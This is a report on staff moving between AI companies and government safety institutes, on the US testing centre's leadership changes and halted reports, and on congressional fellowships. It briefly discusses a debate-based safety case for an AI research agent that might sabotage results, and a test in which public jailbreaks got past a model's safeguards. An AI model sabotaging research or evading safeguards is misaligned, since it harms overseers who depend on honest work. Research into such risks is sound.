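Tests with people then exposed a serious weakness, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can find, even though the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong.

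Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and kept working on the theory. The 2018 proof let the honest debater use unrealistic amounts of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which he wrote with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, showed that for some kinds of problem an honest debater could win with a modest amount, even against an opponent that used vastly more.

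After he joined the institute, debate became part of its work on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long asked for them. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the results. The argument needs four things to be true:

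- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It stays honest while the company uses it.
- The company can tolerate the occasional error.

The paper also sets out the research needed to support these claims, which nobody could yet prove. A month later Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a new form of debate meant to deal with the problem Barnes and Christiano had found. Irving's two co-authors were still at Google DeepMind. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under control, including debate. Its backers included Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic.

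Irving worked on this line of research from its start at OpenAI until it influenced how a government spends research money. It is hard to say what would have happened without him. The institute could have read the early papers, which were public, and funded the same research. But Irving knew which versions had failed and why, and he had working relationships with people who were still trying to fix them. Because of those relationships, an institute scientist also publishes with staff of a company whose models the institute tests, which is normal in science but would be unusual in an inspection body such as a tax inspectorate.

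Debate has so far led to a research programme but no test that developers must pass. Someone who thinks present harms matter more, or who doubts that debate can work, could fairly say that UK AISI took on a former company researcher's priorities along with his skill.

### Christiano's appointment in the United States

Christiano, Irving's co-author on debate, also went into government. He had helped develop training models on human feedback, led a research team at OpenAI, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that affect national security, and to advise on how to reduce the risks.

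In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was announced, VentureBeat cited two anonymous sources who said some NIST staff were threatening to resign over it. The staff feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members give priority to catastrophic risks from AI. The sources also complained that the Commerce Department had rushed the appointment through without telling staff.

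Two anonymous sources cannot show how widely staff shared these views. The complaint about Christiano's outlook has some merit, since NIST's authority depends on a reputation for neutral measurement and he had publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe quite high. But someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely would also bring a view to the job and have to choose what to test. The better safeguard is for the institute to publish its methods so that people with other views can criticise them. Publishing methods would not address the complaint about procedure, which Commerce could have avoided by consulting staff earlier.

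Christiano's ties to AI companies were grounds to ask whether he would be lenient towards them, though the reported objections did not concern this. He had worked at OpenAI, and until he took the government post he was a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first two companies to sign testing agreements with the institute, in August 2024.

That November the American and British institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers tried jailbreaks that were already public, and in most cases these got past the safeguards. The institutes softened this finding by adding that research had found similar weaknesses in other systems. Still, an institute trying to protect Anthropic would probably have left the result out. Readers cannot tell from a published report, however, which tests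 the staff decided not to run.

### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He told CAISI to test AI for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and guard against what he called burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

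The new duties made CAISI's purpose more commercial and nationalist, but they hardly reduced its need for technical staff. Finding a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) in a Chinese model is at least as hard as testing an American model with its developer's help. CAISI's agreements with developers also remained voluntary, so it still needed staff the companies were willing to work with.

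### Burns, Fall and Raman in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. His résumé was close to ideal for the job. He had helped create MMLU, for years one of the most widely used tests of language models. At OpenAI he was lead author of a 2023 paper on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. He had been at Anthropic since December 2024.

Burns lasted only a few days. The White House asked him to resign after it realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report relayed by MeriTalk. The administration was then in a legal battle with the company, which had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, instead reports that Commerce picked somebody else while Burns was still completing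 the formalities of joining. A Commerce official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. In both accounts, Burns never had time to do the job.

Caution about such an appointment is reasonable, because CAISI's director would oversee tests of Anthropic's models while the government was fighting Anthropic in court, and a president may want someone he trusts in the post. But Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic and run the rest of CAISI's work. The government was also less wary of Anthropic's products than of its former employee. The National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos Preview model, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites, even though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

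The administration let people with business interests in AI work on AI policy. Its first two senior AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists with expertise in technology investment, according to the Associated Press. If officials removed Burns because of the quarrel with Anthropic, as some in the government believed, they objected to the particular company he came from, and stricter ethics rules would not have saved his appointment. Other researchers may well hesitate to give up a company salary for a government post that could end within a week.

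Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and was then a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He had long experience managing science but had not come from an AI developer.

Fall's departure became public on 20 July, about three months into the job. Commerce gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports one official as saying that everyone had understood the appointment as interim from the start. That fits poorly with the department's April statement, which called him CAISI's "next Director" and did not mention a time limit. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* counted his exit as the second change of leadership in three months.

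Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as NIST director only two weeks before, on 6 July. He came from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering. A Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop that Raman would "continue to oversee CAISI", so he already had some responsibility for it. The department expected to name a permanent CAISI director within weeks, according to Morris in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

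Associated Press reported on 8 November that Raman was still acting director. By then CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September President Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the old legal definition, as Space.com explains in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the new name does not indicate which systems the centre tests.

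Much of the control over the centre lies with people other than Raman, who holds the title. In about April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report in The Information. In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

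Supporters of the change say it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Staff who sit close to the president's advisers can also influence decisions before they are made. Critics fear the White House could alter or play down findings that the technology industry dislikes. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if this happened, because the centre has become much less public.

### The halt to public reports

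In June 2026 administration officials, including Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order on AI and national security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. CAISI kept testing models and sharing results inside government. A month earlier, the White House had made it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

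Secrecy serves a purpose in some of these cases, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network could help someone repeat the attack. But CAISI could leave out such details and still publish its overall findings, and the order seems to have covered whole assessments. Some officials saw the order as part of a contest over who should control testing, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted a larger role. OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to have more money and duties.

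OpenAI's support may stem from the value it places on competent testers whom its staff have worked with since the Biden administration. The company may also prefer a civilian body with voluntary agreements to security agencies that could delay a launch. Neither motive shows that CAISI had been soft on the company.

The halt appears to have lasted, though it was never complete. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Yet the centre's page on the NIST website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The assessment's title uses the name CAISI, so it probably came out before the centre was renamed in late September. A NIST news list from mid-November also includes guidance from the renamed centre on preparing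 for incidents while training and testing AI. The government may have allowed general advice and reports on Chinese models while holding back reports on American models, but it has published no such rule.

Publication is the main way for outsiders to check whether institute staff hired from AI companies go easy on their old firms. Anyone could read the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and use it as evidence on that question. The newer assessments are kept inside government, so the public and congressional aides who want to know what the tests found have to trust the staff.

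Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a partner. In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that the questions have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tried them on about 30 models, which typically got half the answers right, while the best got about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

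The government chose chemistry as the subject and supplied knowledge of the risks, Scale supplied experience in building tests, and nobody had to change employer. Such partnerships avoid some hiring problems but create their own conflicts of interest. In 2025 Meta, which builds its own AI models, bought 49 per cent of Scale. The centre also needs staff who can tell whether a partner's test is any good, and it struggles to hire them.

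### Moves from government to AI companies

People also move from the institutes to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer who had advised President Biden on economic policy, became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. She left a year later, soon after Trump took office, and joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead its work on beneficial deployments. Her team helps organisations in fields such as health and education use the company's models. Although this is not a lobbying job, a former director's knowledge of how government tests models would be useful to any developer.

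Ben Buchanan has a looser connection, since he never worked at the institute. He was Biden's special adviser on AI, after an earlier IPA assignment. He has since returned to academia at Johns Hopkins University and is an outside adviser to Anthropic. Sunak, who set up the British taskforce as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

An official who hopes to work for a company later has a reason to treat it gently now. This is true even of officials who have never worked in industry, so a ban on hiring from companies would not solve the problem. One piece of evidence suggests Kelly did not favor a future employer. The unflattering report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared while she was director, three months before she left the institute and eventually joined Anthropic, which makes Claude. But one report cannot show what influenced her other decisions,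 such as what the institute tested or how hard it pressed for access.

Departing staff may also know what is in the tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need questions that no model has seen. Even without sharing any questions, a tester who moves to a developer could help it by revealing which subjects the government tests, how many attempts it allows and what result would alarm it.

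## The case for outside-funded experts and the case for permanent staff

UK AISI and CAISI belong to the executive branch, so a legislature that wants to check what ministers, agencies or companies tell it about AI needs technical people of its own. Supporters of fellowships and supporters of permanent staff agree that the US Congress has too few of them, and that AI companies fill the gap with their own briefings. They disagree about whether Congress should bring in outside-funded fellows or hire permanent staff.

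### How wide the gap is

A member of the House may employ only 18 permanent staff, who answer letters, manage the member's schedule and cover every subject the House votes on. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites a count of at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the think tank FAI, told Transformer that aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff to use AI tools, testified to the House in March that staff at every session say they feel behind. This is weaker evidence, because an aide can struggle with a chatbot and still understand a bill.

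The companies have many more people to send. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet had 88, almost as many people as five House offices have on permanent staff. Not all 307 work on AI, because the larger companies also lobby on issues such as privacy and competition.

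Spending on lobbying has risen quickly. Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. For July to September, POGO put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) totals the companies' filings at only $5.79 million and attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of an accounting method from tax law, which the other two did not use. On the lower figure, the three together spent slightly less than Meta, which spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology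 company that quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

These sums show how hard the companies are trying, but not whether their briefings mislead anyone. Some of the companies want more oversight, and much of what their lobbyists tell an aide may be true. The trouble is that the aide can't tell what they have left out. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which has plenty of chip experts and also earns its money from chip sales that Congress may restrict. Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that legislators need a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told". (Transformer reportedly receives money from Coefficient Giving, which has also funded Horizon, though its article favours relying less on fellows.)

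### The case for fellowships

Travis Moore says in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* that as a House staffer he was "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up" and found experts hard to reach. He modelled TechCongress on a programme that brings health professionals to Capitol Hill for a year.

Speed is a large part of the case for outside-funded experts. A new congressional office needs a law, a budget and a director, and any of these can take years. Representative Mark Takano first introduced a bill to revive Congress's old technology office in 2019, and it has still not passed. Horizon, which did not exist then, has been placing fellows for several years. Each fellowship takes months to arrange, but an established programme can send new people every year without asking Congress for anything.

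Fellows also cost the host office no salary. A House member who hires a technologist with the office's own budget has to give up something else, perhaps a caseworker who helps constituents with their pensions. Voters are much more likely to notice unanswered letters than an unchecked definition in an AI bill.

Supporters add that fellowships attract people who would never have applied for a job in Congress. When Moore was planning TechCongress, most people he asked in the technology industry doubted that anyone would leave a high salary to work in a congressional office. He found that many would, because they wanted to work on large problems. Committing to a year is also easier than changing careers. Victoria Houed, a fellow who had hoped to work on consumer protection, ended up in the Speaker's office, where she worked on a broadband bill and helped write a report on competition in digital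 markets. She then went to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy.

Moore says about two-thirds of former fellows move into public service or nonprofits. Because that figure includes nonprofits, the share who give Congress or an agency lasting expertise must be smaller. But some hosts do keep their fellows. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, according to Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

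Hammond instead emphasizes a particular shortage of technical talent on the political right, which FAI's fellowship for existing staff is meant to ease. FAI also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. These trips are a sensible way to learn about models, but they give the companies another chance to brief the people who may regulate them.

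Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico that in an ideal world every relevant office would have permanent experts on emerging technology, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it. He hoped that programmes like Horizon would one day be "no longer necessary". Moore also says that technical expertise in Congress "needs to live in-house". The case for fellowships is therefore mostly as a stopgap until Congress pays for experts itself, and it depends on fellowships not delaying that change.

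### The case for hiring

Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do some good, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Congress decides the size and budget of its own support agencies. Over the past century it built up the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office. Kosar sees technical advice as the next step in turning an assembly of amateurs into a professional legislature.

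Each new fellow has to learn the bills and earn the aides' trust from scratch. Free labour may also weaken the pressure to pay for staff. An office that gets a technologist every January has little reason to ask the appropriations committee for a salary, and the committee can point to the fellow as proof that the office is managing. If donors stopped paying, an office that relied on them would have no salaried post to fill.

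Kosar concedes that Congress won't hire leading AI experts, who can earn far more elsewhere, but thinks it could hire people who know much more than the average legislator. They may know enough to spot a poor definition but may not know enough to judge a test of a model released last month. A specialist who joins the staff at 35 and stays until 60 will also need some way to keep up with the field.

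Cost is a weak objection to hiring more permanent staff, since Congress spends little on itself compared with the rest of government. Kosar blames politics, because voters tend to believe that Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to campaign for more. This also explains why fellowships appeal to members who agree with him that Congress needs more staff.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

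For more than two decades, Congress had its own technical experts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Members had complained for a decade that they had to rely on executive branch scientists to judge projects those scientists wanted to run. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes how the office worked.

The office's governing board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. The office's director sat on the board without a vote. A committee chair could request a study on their own initiative or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board. Other members of Congress had no right to commission a study themselves.

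OTA's staff then assembled a panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed, and hired contractors for knowledge the office lacked. The final report gave options and left the choice to Congress. If OTA had studied the FRONTIER Act's testing rules, its panel might have included a developer, a critic of the industry and someone who builds tests. The report might have described three ways to write the clause, with the likely cost and weakness of each.

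The office produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. In its last years it cost about $22 million a year, or $45 million in today's money, and had around 200 people, counting some contractors.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took years to earn trust. Erica Goldman recounts in *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Board members had their own aides working inside OTA. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and in the choice of panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper critical of President Reagan's missile defence plan, and OTA refused. Goldman treats this as a test of independence that the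 office passed. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, later cited OTA's work on missile defence as proof of its bias.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995 and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee on Congress's own budget, said that OTA had done a good job but duplicated the work of CRS and GAO. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, answered that GAO's staff were accountants and auditors and that CRS was busy with members' requests. A House amendment would have moved OTA's work into CRS with about a third less money. Senate appropriators objected that this would harm CRS, and the transfer never happened. Congress stopped funding OTA but did not repeal the law that created it, so Congress could reopen the office by restoring its funding.

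OTA had lost support because it was slow. Some reports took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that they often arrived after Congress had decided. Goldman thinks the office closed because too few members had ever used it. That explanation fits the rules for requesting studies, which helped keep OTA out of partisan quarrels but gave most members no reason to miss it. However, lack of demand alone doesn't explain the timing, since members had been complaining since the 1970s and OTA survived until the majority changed.

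### GAO's team and the European offices

GAO gradually took over part of OTA's work, publishing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. The team includes scientists, engineers and policy analysts, and it also audits federal science programmes and develops data tools for other auditors. Kosar calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

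GAO's team is permanent only as long as Congress funds it. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 per cent cut to GAO, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *OTA*, a page that campaigns for the old office's return. The cut did not become law. GAO's budget request for 2027 implies that it received about $812 million for 2026, but the agency still expected its total staff to fall 10 per cent below the late-2024 level. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) proposes to write the team into law. That would make it harder for GAO's head to dissolve the team, though Congress could still cut its budget, as it did with OTA.

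Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with outside money. Parliament took over its funding a few years later and made the office permanent in 2001. It is much smaller than OTA was, and is best known for briefings of about four pages that any MP or peer can read. Doctoral students write many of them during fellowships of about three months, usually funded by research councils or scientific societies. A permanent editor works with each student, so the office keeps its standards and contacts when the student leaves.

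The German Bundestag has had a technology assessment office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, so its experts work for the Bundestag without joining parliament's staff. Transformer attributes one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI to the office's survival. The study came out about six months after ChatGPT launched, which is quick by the standards of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but too slow for an aide whose committee is amending a bill that week.

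### Do fellowships replace permanent posts?

POST is encouraging for people who see outside funding as a first step, since Parliament ended up paying for something it had first received almost free. The House's digital service, which followed TechCongress's 2020 fellowship, is similar. In both cases, though, the outsiders demonstrated a service that the whole institution wanted. A fellow in one senator's office mostly demonstrates value to that senator, who cannot create a shared office alone.

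History gives little support to the strongest form of the worry about free labour, which is that it stops Congress from paying for other experts. The first AAAS fellows came to Congress in 1973, just as OTA was starting up, and Congress increased OTA's budget for most of the next two decades while the fellows kept coming. Congress had also been without OTA for about twenty years before TechCongress placed anyone, so the newer programmes cannot be the original cause of the gap.

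But the availability of outside help did feature in the decision to close OTA. The House committee's report cited universities and "a variety of private sector institutions" that could supply what Congress needed. The committee was not referring to fellows, but a future committee could apply the same reasoning to them. Placement programmes could reduce this risk by asking hosts that repeatedly take fellows to pay a growing share of their salaries. TechCongress and Horizon would lose some hosts that way, probably the ones least likely to create a permanent post.

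### What a shared office cannot do

Takano introduced his latest bill on 29 October 2026 to correct several of OTA's faults. It would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and let any member ask for technical help without the board's approval, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. The table compares this proposal with OTA and with a fellow.

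| | OTA | Proposed office | Fellow in a member's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting it | Any member or committee; the board approves major studies | The member and the member's staff |
| How quickly | 18 months or more for some reports | Within 14 days for technical help | As soon as the fellow can answer |
| Whom it serves | Both parties | Both parties | One member |
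| Who pays | Congress | Congress, but the bill names no sum | Usually an outside body |

Even with a two-week deadline, the office could not do everything a fellow does. It has to serve both parties, so it can explain what an amendment would do but should not help one side defeat it. A fellow can take the member's side and suggest which compromise to offer. A fellow can also see drafts early and question lobbyists in person.

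Opponents are more likely to accept a finding from a shared office that their party helps govern than from another senator's fellow. The office can also assign ten specialists to a question that one fellow, however able, would answer from memory. Its staff can remember why Congress rejected a particular clause three years earlier.

Committee staff could combine some advantages of outside-funded experts and permanent staff. They work for one party, attend the important meetings and can stay for years, and Transformer lists more funding for them as one option. But many of their jobs depend on which party has the majority. The majority usually gets about two-thirds of a House committee's budget, so when Democrats take control in January 2027, many Republican committee aides will lose their jobs, including any who know about AI.

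Zach Graves of FAI, who co-wrote a 2018 paper with Kosar on reviving OTA, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year. For about the same money, Congress could put a technologist earning $190,000 a year in each of its 535 members' offices. These technologists would be closer to decisions, but many would repeat each other's work, and Congress would struggle to find 535 good ones. A shared office is the better use of $100 million if members bring it their questions. Graves adds that a revived OTA would have to adapt to a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s.

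The bill also uses part of the fellowship model. The office could appoint scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research groups for up to a year, with measures to limit conflicts of interest. They would bring recent knowledge, and permanent colleagues would remain after they left. A developer's employee could therefore advise Congress on AI while working in an office meant to make Congress less dependent on developers.

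The latest funding request for such an office is $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. At OTA's cost per head, adjusted for inflation, that would pay for about 27 people. If each member of Congress sent the office one question a month, each employee would have to answer roughly one per working day, with no time left for longer studies. If members sent only a few questions, the office would look unnecessary again.

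## The charge that donors and companies gain influence

A fellow costs the host office nothing because an outside funder pays, and critics ask what the funder gets in return. Politico made the fullest case against outside-funded fellows in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, its investigation of the Horizon Institute. Four days later, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that an organisation with billionaire backers and ties to leading AI firms was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

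That sentence runs together three accusations, any of which could be true without the others:

- Financial gain. A donor who owns part of an AI company pays for fellows, and the fellows help to write rules that make the company worth more. To show this, a critic would have to know what the donor owns, what the fellow worked on, and whether the rule favoured that company over its rivals.
- Promotion of beliefs. A donor thinks that certain risks deserve priority and pays people who are likely to agree. The evidence would lie in how the programme finds and chooses fellows, and in whether they press the donor's view on the office. It doesn't matter here whether the donor makes or loses money.
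- Concealment. The public, or even the host office, does not know who is paying. Here a critic would compare what the donor and the programme published with what they held back.

### Horizon's fellows and its money in 2023

Politico found more than a dozen Horizon fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed with Senator Josh Hawley that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow came to Congress directly from OpenAI.

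Politico asked the host offices what their fellows did.

| Host office | Fellow's field | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing; the senator makes his own decisions |
| Sen. Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The fellow always works under senior aides |
| Sen. Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply |
| Sen. Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
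| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's own priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing and research |

Other current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Some were at think tanks that advise Washington on AI, such as the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

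Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first cohort. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before they could set up their own organisation. He said that even then, Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, then gave Horizon much more, $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's 2027 offer to a mid-level fellow is worth about $150,000, including benefits and professional development. At that rate, $11.8 million would pay for nearly 80 one-year placements, before Horizon's own running costs, and Horizon had placed just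 over 80 fellows by January 2026. The couple's money could therefore have covered a large share of Horizon's fellows, though Horizon says it has many donors.

### Would Horizon's donors profit?

Tim Stretton directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group POGO. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws on subjects where their backers might gain. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices.

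Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy did have financial and personal ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

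Levine answered that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. These replies answer part of the charge, but in October 2023 a major donor to Horizon still owned part of a company that Congress was considering regulating.

It is harder to show that the fellows' work would have made him money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing that only a few companies could cope with. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, also thought that such rules would favour today's leading companies. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced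 models would instead burden companies with vast resources and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems.

They may be right about different start-ups. If a licence cost $10 million a year and applied only to the most powerful models, a start-up with a small model would pay nothing, as Levine says. A start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to pay, and the fee would be a much greater burden for it than for OpenAI. Licensing would then protect the leaders from their most dangerous competitors without affecting most small companies.

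But the leading companies disagreed about licensing. Altman urged Congress to adopt it and made the case in person to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023, so the senator did not need a fellow from OpenAI to hear it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company in which Moskovitz held shares, opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners". Politico does not report what the fellow did on the licensing plan or whether he still held any OpenAI shares.

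Stretton had good reason to call this a conflict of interest, because a conflict exists whether or not anyone acts on it. No document published by Politico or the Washington Examiner shows a fellow changing a rule in a way that profited a donor.

In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He no longer stands to profit from those shares, but the charity does. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public in what may be a record offering, and if the company prospers, the charity will have more to spend on the causes Moskovitz favours, which include AI safety. The transfer should therefore reassure people who worried about his personal gain, but it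 doesn't address concerns about his views.

### Did Horizon choose fellows for their beliefs?

Raji and Venkatasubramanian cared at least as much about ideas as about money. Raji feared that talk of human extinction would draw lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely they were. He also thought Congress would focus on AI only once, so time spent on distant risks would leave less for present ones.

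Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and that its fellows disagreed about that risk. Levine said that Open Philanthropy funded many people who did not share its concerns. A spokesperson for RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, said that analysts could and should study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

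Politico found a document that casts some doubt on the denial of screening. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider people who shared its own interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also welcomed "ideological diversity" and said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, the sentence about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. Someone interested in AI catastrophe could study it for years and conclude that it is very unlikely, but most people who choose to study it probably think it is worth worrying about.

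A programme can also attract like-minded people without screening anyone. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* advertised Horizon to readers, many of whom already worried about AI. Horizon also recruits more widely, and universities such as Binghamton and Rutgers have circulated its calls for applications to their students.

The Washington Examiner looked for signs of Moskovitz's views in fellows' work. Many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China, and two of Horizon's published fellow profiles mention export controls. Both fellows received offers to stay in government. One did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. But the bureau administers export controls, so a fellow there would study them whatever Moskovitz thought.

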